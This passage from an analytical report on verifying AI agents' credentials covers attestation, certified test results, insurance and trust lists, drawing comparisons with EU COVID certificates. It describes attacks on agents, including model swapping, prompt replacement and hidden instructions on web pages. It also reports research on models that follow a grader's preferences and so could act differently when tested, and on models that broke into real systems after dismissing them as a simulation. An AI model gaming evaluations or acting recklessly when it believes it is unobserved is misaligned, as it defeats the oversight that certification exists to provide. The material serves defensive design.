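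An agent could also pass the test, however good the detector, by forwarding the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use and returning the watermarked reply, then doing its everyday work with a cheaper model. The checks at each later meeting wouldn't expose this, because they test whether the agent can do a task and has kept its place in the conversation.

### What changes after the measurement

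A measurement describes software at the moment it loaded. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. With an agent, much of what matters arrives after loading. Its memory fills up as it works, and a fare-search tool can start returning different results without any change to the agent's own code. Jin and colleagues deliberately load the developer's part of the agent after the measurement, so that the developer can keep the prompt secret.

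In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) narrow this gap by checking the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt when a request arrives. They simulated groups of university offices whose agents ask one another for student records, and ran most attacks 75 times across five models. Without any defence, every attempt to swap the model succeeded, because the substitute did its job and gave no reason to object. The check stopped all of these attempts, and every attempt to replace the system prompt. When the model's own refusal was the only protection, just 27% of system prompt replacements were stopped. The check made no difference to prompt injection, because the hidden instructions arrive in the data and every hash still matches. About half of those attempts failed with or without it.

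The perfect scores mostly show that a program can compare two hashes. The simulation ran in a single process, where nobody could falsify a measurement. The software Nguyen and Husain released for real use relies on reports from the computer that runs the agent, and they say it cannot detect false reports if that computer is compromised. Secure hardware is supposed to solve that problem.

In 2025 researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack that extracts secret keys from protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, SecurityWeek reported. Some of these keys can also be used to undermine Nvidia's equivalent. Someone with a stolen signing key could produce a false report that passes the signature check. The attack requires physical access, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats machines in guarded data centres as better protected. Guards can help keep intruders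 out, but a dishonest operator that keeps the machine in its own office could still carry out the attack. A checking service therefore needs to know who has physical control of the machine as well as which chip is inside.

### An untouched model with harmful instructions

Suppose a fraudster downloads a well-known open model and, without changing its weights, writes a system prompt telling it to claim refunds from airlines for delays that never happened. The model's hash matches the published value, the developer's signature is valid and the hardware is genuine. Every statement in the agent's credential is true, so the agent passes if the airline checks only these things.

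A measurement identifies code but doesn't show what the code will do. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system described in their paper as proof of safety. One guardrail they ran caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and the proof that it had run was just as valid for the messages it missed.

Measuring the prompt as well would help only if someone independent had approved it. In Nguyen and Husain's scheme, the organisation that runs the agent decides which prompt to approve. If a fraudster runs the agent, the airline would learn only that the agent is following the fraudster's instructions. The scheme is still useful against an outsider who tampers with an honest company's agent.

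An outside issuer could read and approve prompts instead. But companies treat them as trade secrets and can rewrite them at any time, and a personal assistant's instructions may include its user's private preferences. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's observed actions by checking that they stay within the job the agent is permitted to do. The proposal is for supercomputing centres, which can watch everything an agent does on their machines, whereas an airline handling an agent's refund claim sees only the claim.

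### A harmless model that matches nothing

Suppose a small travel agency fine-tunes the same model, training it a little further so that it answers customers in Welsh. The agency is honest and the model is no more dangerous than before. But changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so the checking service finds no match. The hash doesn't show how many weights changed. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service to accept a range of values, which works for version numbers but not for hashes.

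The agency might get the same result without any training. People who run open models on their own computers often use quantised copies, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. The developer's signature covers only the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None included enough detail about the conversion for a stranger to repeat it under known conditions and compare the result.

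Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the files from four collections. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the files of the most common type. When they added two missing details, including a setting for how the computer rounds intermediate results, seven of eight files matched exactly. So two honest people can convert the same model and get different hashes.

The agency could sign a record of its base model, training data and settings. The airline would then know how the model was made, but not whether the changes were harmless, and the fraudster could sign a similar record. The checking service would have to test the model's behaviour or refuse every model it doesn't recognise, and refusing would shut out many people who modify or host their own models.

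### The clinic's word

The EU's health certificate also recorded provenance. A vaccination entry gave the product, its manufacturer, the date and the number of doses. A country could use this to accept some vaccines and not others. But no instrument measured what was injected, so the issuer relied on the clinic's word that it had given the dose. If the clinic lied, the certificate still passed every check.

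Attestation improves on this when the agent's software and model both run on secure hardware, because the chip's report of what it loaded doesn't depend on the operator. If the model is hosted and nobody attests it, the airline again has to take someone's word for what is running, much as it took the clinic's word.

An airline can learn less from even an accurate record of an agent's model than a border officer could learn from the name of a vaccine. Large trials had measured what each vaccine did, and every dose of a product was supposed to be the same. The refund fraudster's agent has the same model hash as an honest agent running the unmodified model, so the airline can't use the hash to tell them apart.

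## Certified properties: what a test result can vouch for

To tell the refund fraudster's agent from an honest one, an airline needs evidence of how each agent behaves. Someone has to test the agents, and the airline has to decide how far to rely on the results.

A certified property has four parts: a claim, the test behind it, the conditions of the test, and the issuer who signs the result. Suppose a laboratory tests the assistant that booked the flight to Boston and signs this credential:

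| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant does not obey instructions hidden in web pages |
| Test | 3,000 runs on pages with planted instructions, no failures |
| Conditions | Release 4.1 with its standard prompt and fare-search tool, November 2026 |
| Issuer | The laboratory |

An airline that saw only the claim could not tell whether the laboratory had run 3,000 tests or three. Without the conditions, it could not tell whether the result applied to the agent it was dealing with. It would also need evidence that the agent was release 4.1, which remote attestation can sometimes supply.

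Developers already describe their models' abilities, risks and test results in system cards. But the developer chooses the tests, grades them and decides when to update the card. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted in *IDs for AI Systems* that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the model's card since its first release.

A company can also hire an auditor to examine its procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers the management system, not the behaviour of any agent. An auditor might confirm that a manager approves every new system prompt, even if no one has checked whether the agent follows it.

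### What issuers could certify

Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain an identifier and other information, such as test results and certifications. In one of their scenarios, a user is about to send sensitive information to another person's agent and wants to know that nobody has hijacked the agent. A trusted third party searches the agent's history for hidden instructions and adds a certification to the ID if it finds none.

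A third party can certify one running copy of an agent instead of a whole release. That suits agents because two copies of the same assistant can behave differently once one of them has read a hostile page. But the third party sees the whole conversation, and its certification covers only what the agent has read so far. Chan and colleagues suggest the third party could run behavioural tests on the agent instead. They also warn that a verifiable ID can be inaccurate, because a trusted issuer can sign incorrect information by mistake.

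*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the businesses and people agents deal with could demand certification as agents take on more complex roles. Proposals and products so far mainly cover competence, resistance to hostile instructions, adherence to limits, and insurance.

Xu and colleagues' example of a competence credential records an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents, along with separate scores such as 0.75 for using a shopping site. It also links to the full report and includes a hash of the test data, so a verifier can find out which tasks the agent faced. It doesn't record which model, prompt or tools the agent used. An airline also couldn't work out from the 0.75 how often the agent will book the wrong flight, although this matters more to the traveller than to the airline.

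A service has less need for a certificate that an agent respects limits, because it can often enforce them itself. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual, and a way to undo mistakes. These work even if the agent has been hijacked and ignores its permissions. It is harder for such checks to replace a certificate that an agent resists hostile instructions, because the service cannot see what the agent read before it arrived.

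Some proposals combine several properties into one grade. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft at the IETF, defines five trust levels, from L0 to L4. An agent reaches L3 once the issuer has verified the origin of its code and the agent has passed an automated security scan. L4 also requires a manual audit by a qualified person and is meant for uses such as regulated finance and healthcare. A bank's software can easily check such a grade against a minimum. But the draft's threat model excludes prompt injection, so an agent with the highest grade might still obey an instruction hidden on a travel blog.

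### Certification schemes in 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that wants to combine insurance, audits and certification for agents. It came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls. Outside auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the results and issues the certificate, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

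The standard calls for these tests at least every three months:

| Property | What the testers try |
|---|---|
| Resistance to hostile instructions | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and malicious use of the agent's tools |
| Respect for limits | Getting the agent to take unauthorised actions or open restricted information |
| Staying on topic | Drawing the agent into subjects outside its job, such as politics or medical advice |
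| Accuracy | Getting the agent to make things up |
| Harmless output | Provoking offensive, biased or deceptive replies |

AIUC's list of requirements sets no maximum failure rates. In an example the company submitted, the risk is that an agent might pay an unauthorised refund. The assessment report records the standard the agent had to meet and what the testers found, and the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bank buying a customer service agent has time to read such a report, but an airline's checkout has only a second or two to deal with a visiting agent, so the credential itself would have to include the result.

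Other parts of the certificate concern the company. The British standards body BSI carries out the audit side of AIUC-1. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the audit covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well.

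Zeltser worries mainly about AIUC's incentives, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This does give AIUC a reason to be strict, but only for agents that it insures and losses that its policies cover. The company seeking certification also decides which of its agents to submit, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent".

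Conscium, a British company, tests agents for particular jobs. Its VerifyAX platform surrounds an agent with simulated people, some helpful and some trying to mislead it, and a separate AI model grades the conversations. Some questions can't be answered from the evidence, which tests whether the agent admits this or guesses. The British government's venture fund for national security is backing a pilot, according to Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026). The pilot will examine how useful the assessments are before an agent starts work and whether later monitoring can detect changes. Demand for certificates has therefore outpaced evidence that they predict anything. BSI launched its own assurance schemes in October, including one for the performance of large language models (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning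 biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

### What insurance adds

Insurance determines who pays after an agent fails. Ordinary business policies increasingly exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which develops standard policy forms for insurers, introduced an exclusion for injury and damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Specialist insurers have started to offer the missing cover. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one such policy for small and medium-sized firms.

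ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers what the company's agents do for the customers that deploy them. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test carefully, but it can also make money on an agent that fails often. If one booking in a thousand goes wrong and costs someone $50, the average loss is 5 cents per booking, and an insurer that charges comfortably more than that per booking will make a profit. A credential that shows insurance cover is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, though it may still be worth having if the policy's terms cover the airline's losses.

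### Three thousand runs without a failure

The laboratory's credential lists 3,000 runs and no failures. To see how much this proves, suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the runs are independent. The agent then passes one run with probability 1 − *p* and all 3,000 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be about 8 in 100 trillion, so the test rules that rate out. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would get a clean result about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The failure rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5% is the 95% upper bound. For *n* clean runs, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

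The bound matters more as the number of transactions grows:

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million transactions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 5,000 | About 0.06% | About 600 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

The agent may be much better than its bound, but the laboratory cannot show this without more runs. Most small developers could not afford three million runs. If the agent had failed once in the 3,000 runs, the bound would have risen to about 0.16%, or 1,600 failures a day.

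A large total can also hide small samples. If a laboratory divided 5,000 runs equally among ten kinds of attack, it would have 500 runs of each, and the bound for any one kind would be about 0.6%. Repeating the same attack has a similar effect. If the laboratory wrote 30 hostile pages and ran the agent on each 100 times, it would learn a lot about those pages but have only 30 examples of what attackers might write. Even if the agent passed every run, nearly 10% of such pages could fool it.

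Retakes weaken the result further. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test. If the developer can take the test 20 times and publish only the best result, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to about 64%. The issuer can prevent this selective publication by recording every attempt in the credential.

### When use does not resemble the test

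All these figures depend on the assumption that the airline's transactions resemble the laboratory's runs. That assumption is reasonable for light bulbs, because an engineer can pick a random sample from the production line and test it under normal conditions. It is weaker for an agent that people are trying to deceive. An attacker who finds one page that fools the assistant can copy it to thousands of websites. A trick that the laboratory would have encountered once in a thousand runs could then turn up in a large share of the agent's searches.

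Ordinary use also changes an assistant. The laboratory tested release 4.1 with its standard prompt, but each user's assistant collects its own memories, connected accounts and instructions. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after a material change, such as new models, prompts, tools, memory, permissions or customers. A busy personal assistant could go through several of these changes in a week. For an OpenAI Dot, the laboratory would also have to test every model that might handle a booking.

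An agent may behave differently because it believes someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which preference its behaviour matched. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. The run had no safety training, so finished products may behave better. But a model with this tendency could do well in a certification test by working out what the testing laboratory wanted, and then treat travellers differently.

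*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. The assessment does not establish how the same models would have behaved if they had known the systems were real. It does show that a test can understate as well as overstate how well a model would behave with real customers, because the model may behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation.

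An issuer could reduce this problem by testing agents in ordinary use, much as shops hire mystery shoppers. Its staff could open normal user accounts, ask for real bookings and place harmless hidden instructions on live web pages. The agent would then have fewer clues that it was being tested. The issuer could also collect reports of failures from airlines and banks, which would show whether agents with good scores fail less often.

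### Audited developers and unknown agents

The official checks that are furthest along apply to the companies that build the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

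Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Even if an auditor examines Meta and finds excellent controls, the refund fraudster could still be running Llama on his own computer. The audit report may be accurate, but it has no bearing on his claims. It also doesn't count in favor of an honest travel agency that builds on Llama, because the auditor never looked at the agency's prompt or tools.

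Testing the model itself would come a little closer to testing the agent. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), banks could treat a planned government check of powerful models as a seal of inspection. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular agent is properly controlled. AIUC acknowledges that it sells an alternative, but the fraudster's unmodified copy of Llama supports its argument.

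Developer audits can still help with provenance. The airline would have better reason to believe OpenAI's statement of which model handled a booking if an audit had covered the company's records of this, but it would still need a separate test of the agent's behaviour.

### What a vaccination record stood for

A restaurant that checked health certificates in 2021 wanted to keep out people who might infect other customers. The certificate showed which vaccine doses a person had received and when, because nobody could directly certify that the person wouldn't infect others. Governments relied on evidence that vaccinated people were less likely to catch the virus and pass it on.

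That evidence was sound at first, but the size of the effect depended on the variant. In *Effect of Covid-19 Vaccination on Transmission of Alpha and Delta Variants* (2022), Eyre, Taylor and colleagues used English contact-tracing records to measure how often the contacts of infected people tested positive. Two doses of the Pfizer vaccine reduced transmission to contacts by 68% with Alpha and 50% with Delta, compared with no vaccination. Two doses of AstraZeneca reduced it by 52% with Alpha and 24% with Delta, and the effect on Delta had largely gone 12 weeks after the second dose.

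Omicron also weakened the argument that vaccinated people were less likely to catch the virus at all. In *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (2022), Andrews, Stowe and colleagues found that about six months after two Pfizer doses, the vaccine still prevented about 63% of symptomatic infections with Delta, but only about 9% with Omicron. A booster restored much of the protection for a time.

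A two-dose certificate remained accurate throughout. The customer had received that product on those dates, and the signature still matched. But the certificate had become a much poorer guide to whether she would infect people nearby.

The laboratory's credential could lose its value in the same way. Suppose that in January someone invents a new method of hiding instructions, and it fools release 4.1 most of the time. The assistant will still have passed 3,000 runs in November, so an airline that checks the credential will find nothing wrong. An expiry date would limit the damage, but the issuer has to choose it before anyone knows when the new method will appear.

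An attacker may choose a certified assistant because airlines trust it, whereas Omicron did not evolve to exploit restaurants that checked certificates. Researchers could also track the decline in vaccine protection because England tested millions of people and kept records of their vaccinations. No comparable record links agents' certificates to their later failures, so a test score could become nearly worthless without any airline noticing.

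Once somebody discovers the new method, however, the laboratory can run the same release on a few thousand new pages and have an answer the same day, whereas vaccine researchers had to wait for enough people to fall ill.

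## Issuing and checking credentials at scale

An airline that wants to rely on a laboratory's signed test result needs the laboratory's public key and some reason to think that the key belongs to a competent laboratory. One laboratory and one airline can settle this by phone, but thousands of issuers and services cannot. The EU faced a smaller version of this problem in 2021. Exchanging keys in pairs would have taken 351 separate arrangements among the 27 member states (27 × 26 ÷ 2), but with a shared exchange each country needed only one.

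### From the clinic to the restaurant

Suppose Ana Silva gets her second dose of the Pfizer vaccine at a clinic in Lisbon in July 2021, and in August she wants to eat at a restaurant in Vienna. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) lists what her certificate contains:

| Field | Ana's certificate |
|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Silva, Ana; 14 March 1985 |
| Disease | COVID-19 |
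| Vaccine type, product and manufacturer | mRNA vaccine, Comirnaty, BioNTech |
| Dose | 2 of 2 |
| Date of the latest dose | 5 July 2021 |
| Country of vaccination | Portugal |
| Issuer | The Portuguese health authority |
| Certificate identifier | A unique string with no link to her passport or identity card number |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1073* (2021) set the scheme's technical details and did not let countries add fields of their own. It appeared the day before the scheme began.

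A nurse types Ana's details into Portugal's issuing app. In the template set out in *Guidelines on Technical Specifications for EU Digital COVID Certificates Volume 4* (2022), from the eHealth Network of EU national health authorities, the app computes a hash of the details and sends only the hash to a national signing service. The service signs the hash with the country's private key and returns the signature. This keeps Ana's name from the signing service and the private key from the clinic. Countries were free to build their systems differently.

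The app then combines the details with the signature, an expiry date and a short identifier for the key. It compresses the package and rewrites it in the 45 characters that QR codes store most efficiently. The recommended settings add enough extra data for a phone to read the code even if about a quarter of it is damaged, so a creased printout still works. Ana can get the code free on paper, on her phone or both.

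Portugal also sends its public keys to the gateway, a central system run by the European Commission that holds the signing authorities' keys and no personal data. Austria's system collects every country's keys from it, and the waiter's app downloads any new ones once a day. The eHealth Network estimated that if 30 countries each added a key every month, the app would hold 1,800 keys after five years. They would take up less than a megabyte.

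At the door, the waiter scans Ana's code. The app unpacks it, uses the identifier to find the right Portuguese key and checks the signature. It also applies the local rules, because a genuine certificate may show too few doses. If both checks pass, the screen turns green and shows just enough detail to link the certificate to Ana. The waiter compares this with her identity card, a step the eHealth Network called "indispensable", since a friend could otherwise use a copy. The app can do all this offline, and it must not store or forward what it scanned.

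### What each design choice cost

The Regulation gave no legal basis for an EU database of certificate holders. Anyone who broke into the gateway would therefore have found no medical records. But the Commission also had no records to search for suspicious patterns, and a restaurant in Vienna had to rely on every participating country to supervise its own clinics.

Ana's details are still readable after the certificate is signed. The waiter's screen shows little, but his phone has received the vaccine product, the doses and the dates, and a different app could save them all. EU rules prohibited saving them, but the QR code could not prevent it. The eHealth Network allowed for phone apps that would reveal only selected details, but such an app would have needed a temporary signature from the national system, so the holder would have had more contact with the issuer.

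Paper certificates let people without smartphones use the scheme, but anyone could photocopy them. The template included a one-time code, valid for about two hours, that would let only one phone register each certificate. The first version left this code out, and even with it a photocopy would have scanned correctly. Checkers therefore had to rely mainly on the identity card to link a certificate to a person.

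The designers also published their specifications and software. By December 2022, 49 countries and territories outside the EU had joined, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) credits open standards with making it easier to join. The EU did not publish the list of keys at first, although Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands published copies, according to LFPH, the Linux Foundation's public health project. The Commission's *EU DCC Trust List* later gave everyone access to a signed archive, updated daily.

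### Why the Dutch team left the standard behind

The W3C, which sets many web standards, has a general format for signed statements called Verifiable Credentials (VC). The people who built the Dutch and EU certificates wanted to use it. In a 2021 email to an IETF mailing list, *Interest COVID-19 'passport' standardization?*, Dirk-Willem van Gulik explained why they ended up with "something not quite VC".

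His two main requirements were that the check work entirely offline and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to use it for surveillance. Online lookups conflict with both. A credential can contain a web address where the verifier finds the issuer's key or the meaning of a term. If the waiter's app has to visit that address, the check fails in a cellar restaurant with no signal. The visit also tells whoever runs the site that a check is taking place.

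An issuer could exploit this to track Ana by putting a unique address in her certificate. Every request for that address would then reveal that someone was checking her, and often roughly where. Van Gulik called such certificates "spiked". Asking the issuer whether a certificate is still valid would reveal the same information.

Van Gulik also blamed the inflexible software then available for the standard, and a strong wish to avoid any central party. His email is one participant's account, and others on the list saw less difference between the formats. Eric Rescorla, the security engineer he was replying to, thought the proposals with and without Verifiable Credentials were about equally capable.

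Later work on the EU certificate suggests that the lookups were a bigger obstacle than the format. By June 2022 the eHealth Network's template included support for a simple version of Verifiable Credentials. The checking app would download the keys of listed issuers in advance, so it would not have to contact anyone during a check. If an issuer was not on the list, the app would prompt its user to decide whether to trust that issuer, though a waiter checking certificates may have little basis for deciding. An airline that accepts AI agents could also use the standard format and download the keys in advance.

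### Who decides which issuers count

The US federal government left electronic certificates mostly to states and companies, as *Blockchain for Electronic Vaccine Certificates* describes. Most vaccinated Americans received a paper card. Rescorla called these cards trivially forgeable in *Notes on Implementing Vaccine Passports*, a 2021 post on his blog, Educated Guesswork. They were also cheap and quick to issue. About 25 people, each with a stack of cards, were checking in patients where he was vaccinated, and he doubted that clinics could have produced cards with holograms at that pace.

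New York's digital certificate, the Excelsior Pass, drew on the state's own vaccination registries. According to *Vaccine Passports and Indian Country*, it had no link to the registries of other states or the federal government. A New Yorker vaccinated in New Jersey could therefore be missing from the records the pass used.

A private coalition called VCI developed the SMART Health Card, a format that could work across state lines. VCI's steering group included the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Apple. The cards became available in the summer of 2021, and VCI said that by October more than 150 million Americans could get their vaccination records in verifiable digital form. Like the EU certificate, a SMART Health Card is a signed QR code that works when printed on paper.

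The two schemes differ in how a verifier gets the issuer's key. A SMART Health Card includes a web address where the issuer publishes its key. But anyone can set up a website and publish a key, and a verifier can't tell from the address whether its owner has vaccinated anyone. In Educated Guesswork's *Authentication for Vaccine Passports*, Rescorla considered this problem largely unsolved. He imagined two travellers, one vaccinated at CVS and one at Walgreens, whose airline accepts only one pharmacy's credentials. Everyone needed the same list of issuers, and no government was providing one.

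VCI made its own directory, starting with what VCI (2021) considered the most direct and familiar sources, such as pharmacies and laboratories. Eventually hundreds of organisations issued cards. The Commons Project Foundation, a member of VCI's steering group, ran a related registry called the CommonTrust Network under policies set by VCI. A free app checked cards against this registry.

In the EU, a clinic could get its certificates accepted by working through its national authority. In the US, a clinic had to satisfy VCI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, if it wanted its certificates accepted at venues that used the coalition's list. VCI asked verifiers to follow a code of conduct that prohibited storing cards, while the EU banned retention by law.

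### The one travel tool that every member state used

The European Court of Auditors examined four tools that the EU had developed for €71 million to ease travel and trace infections. Only the certificate was a clear success. The European Court of Auditors' *Facilitating travel during the pandemic* (2023) gives these figures:

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| COVID certificate | All 27 member states and 45 other countries and territories; more than 1.7 billion issued by March 2022 |
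| Contact-tracing gateway | 83% of the data came from users in Germany |
| Digital passenger locator form | Four member states; Italy issued more than nine in ten forms |
| Exchange platform for locator forms | 256 exchanges by February 2022, all but one from Spain |

The locator forms came after some countries had built their own, and several governments had legal concerns about sharing data. The certificate was ready before countries had finished vaccinating. The European Court of Auditors' *Tools facilitating travel within the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) also reports that member states' travel restrictions had become much more alike within a month after the Regulation entered into force.

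Timing and the certificate's modest requirements probably both mattered a great deal. A country had to share its public keys and accept other countries' certificates, but it could keep its own health records and apps. The auditors were judging whether the tools made travel easier, so their findings don't show how carefully anyone checked the certificates.

### How often did venues really scan?

Every member state that answered a Commission survey in November 2022 had used the certificate domestically as well as for travel, most commonly for events, cultural activities and restaurants. The survey doesn't show whether venues actually checked certificates. *From Pandemic Response to Kill the Clipboard* (2026) reports that venues found it easier to scan phones than to inspect paper, but busy staff may find it even easier to skip the check.

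Good measurements of scanning are scarce, partly because of the privacy rules. Issuers were not notified of checks, and the apps could not keep the details. An app could have counted its scans anonymously, but the count would have missed guests who entered without being scanned. Measuring how often this happened would have required observers at the door or test customers with invalid codes.

Small lapses add up because the check has two steps, scanning the code and looking at an identity card. Suppose waiters scan 80% of guests' codes and check identity cards for half of those guests. A guest with a fake code gets in 20% of the time, when nobody scans it. A guest with a friend's genuine code gets in 60% of the time, because waiters complete both steps for only 40% of guests. Glancing at a code without scanning it tells a waiter almost nothing, since a valid certificate and a train ticket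 look much alike. The restaurant also loses a sale whenever it turns someone away.

### Who could keep the list for agents

An airline's computers would carry out both steps every time. But they need a trust list, and there are several candidates to keep one:

| Possible keeper | What it could vouch for | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | The legal identity of people and companies | Key systems for electronic passports, and the EU gateway as a model |
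| Card networks | Agents approved for shopping and payment | Live schemes from Visa and Mastercard |
| Web infrastructure firms | Which operator sent a request, and how its agents have behaved on other sites | Support for Web Bot Auth from Cloudflare and Vercel |
| Legal-entity registries | The organisation behind an agent, and who may act for it | Identifiers for 3.4 million organisations; credentials for agents are a proposal |
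| Model developers | Their own models, and the software of agents they host | Tools for signing models, which NVIDIA uses for its catalogue |
| Open registries | Who registered a key, and that nobody has altered the entry | Sigstore's log for software; AgentDID, a research design |

EU issuers all signed the same few kinds of health record, so an app checking them needed to know little more than which keys belonged to which country. An airline that accepts a laboratory's signature on a test result shouldn't also accept it on a customer's spending limit. A trust list for agents therefore has to record both each issuer's key and what that issuer may sign.

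Card networks have the most practical experience so far. According to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), Visa and Mastercard have both handled agents' transactions in production since December 2025. The networks already decide which banks may issue their cards and have procedures for disputed payments. Their lists are less useful to a government office that receives a benefits claim from an agent, because the claim involves no card payment.

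The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system that gives each registered organisation a unique code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The G20 countries prompted the system's creation after the 2008 financial crisis to make derivatives markets more transparent. A newer digital version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), lets a person prove her role in an organisation through a chain of signatures.

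*When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) gives the example of an importer in Rotterdam. A hardware key can prove that an agent is running on a particular device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer or that the employee who authorised it had the power to do so. The vLEI is meant to supply that proof. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, so he has an interest in the vLEI's adoption, but a supplier about to ship goods on an agent's order does need to know both things.

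GLEIF proposes extending the chain to agents with Agent Mandate Credentials. It expects companies to run agents in groups, often for short tasks, and to grant and withdraw the agents' authority frequently. Having an outside issuer approve each agent would slow this down. The importer could instead prove its identity through GLEIF and sign its agents' mandates itself, much as Portugal signed certificates under its own national key.

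This work is at an early stage. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a prototype that a Bank for International Settlements project tested with commercial banks and financial technology firms. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an independent draft from October, ties the identifiers to a protocol for agents. Kech told Trade Treasury Payments that the LEI meets all needs in capital markets, its original use. However, the traveller who wants to fly to Boston has no LEI, and neither do most small shops. An LEI also doesn't show how its holder behaves. The refund fraudster might obtain one by registering a company, although the airline would then at least have a company to pursue.

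Web infrastructure firms could add evidence of how agents behave, because they see traffic to many websites. If an operator's agents flood one shop with requests, such a firm could warn other shops. It sees much less of what happens after a sale, such as an airline discovering that a refund claim was false.

An open registry would let small developers publish their keys without needing permission from a card network or a large technology company. The hard part is deciding whom to admit, because fraudsters can register too unless someone screens applicants, and then the registry's value depends on the screening. Putting the list on a blockchain doesn't change this. Rescorla saw no useful role for blockchains in vaccine certificates, because a certificate is one authority's statement and the verifier only needs to know which authorities to accept. The same argument applies to a laboratory's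 test result.

No candidate can vouch for everything the airline might want to know, so the airline would probably combine several lists. It might rely on banks for customers' identities, on GLEIF for companies' identities and on laboratories it has chosen itself for test results.

### Checks that leave a record

Automatic checking doesn't rely on people, such as waiters, who get tired. An airline's software can verify every signature on every booking and test whether every agent holds its private key. The airline can still set the software up badly, for example by letting agents through whenever a check takes too long, and that mistake would affect every customer at once. But it would be easier to find than lax checking by thousands of waiters, because an auditor could send test requests around the clock.

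The software can also record each check with almost no effort. The waiter in Vienna was supposed to keep nothing from Ana's certificate, but an airline's server can save the agent's credential, the time and the page it requested. An agent that compares fares on 20 websites could leave 20 such records within a minute. If it shows the same public key everywhere, the sites could combine their records into a history of what its principal was looking for. Using a separate key for each site would make this harder.

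Airlines are always online, so their engineers may be inclined to contact the issuer for each check. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) warns, in discussing SMART Health Cards, that this would bring back a central log. The engineers could instead download the keys once a day, following the European example.

Payments are harder to keep private. The EU scheme could not detect twenty people showing the same certificate on one evening, and relied on identity cards to stop them. Catching copies of an agent that overspend a single mandate requires a running record of purchases, which a wallet or card network could keep. The airline doesn't need that record to answer a fare search. It could check the agent's signature and then delete the credential.

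## Expiry and revocation: keeping a credential true

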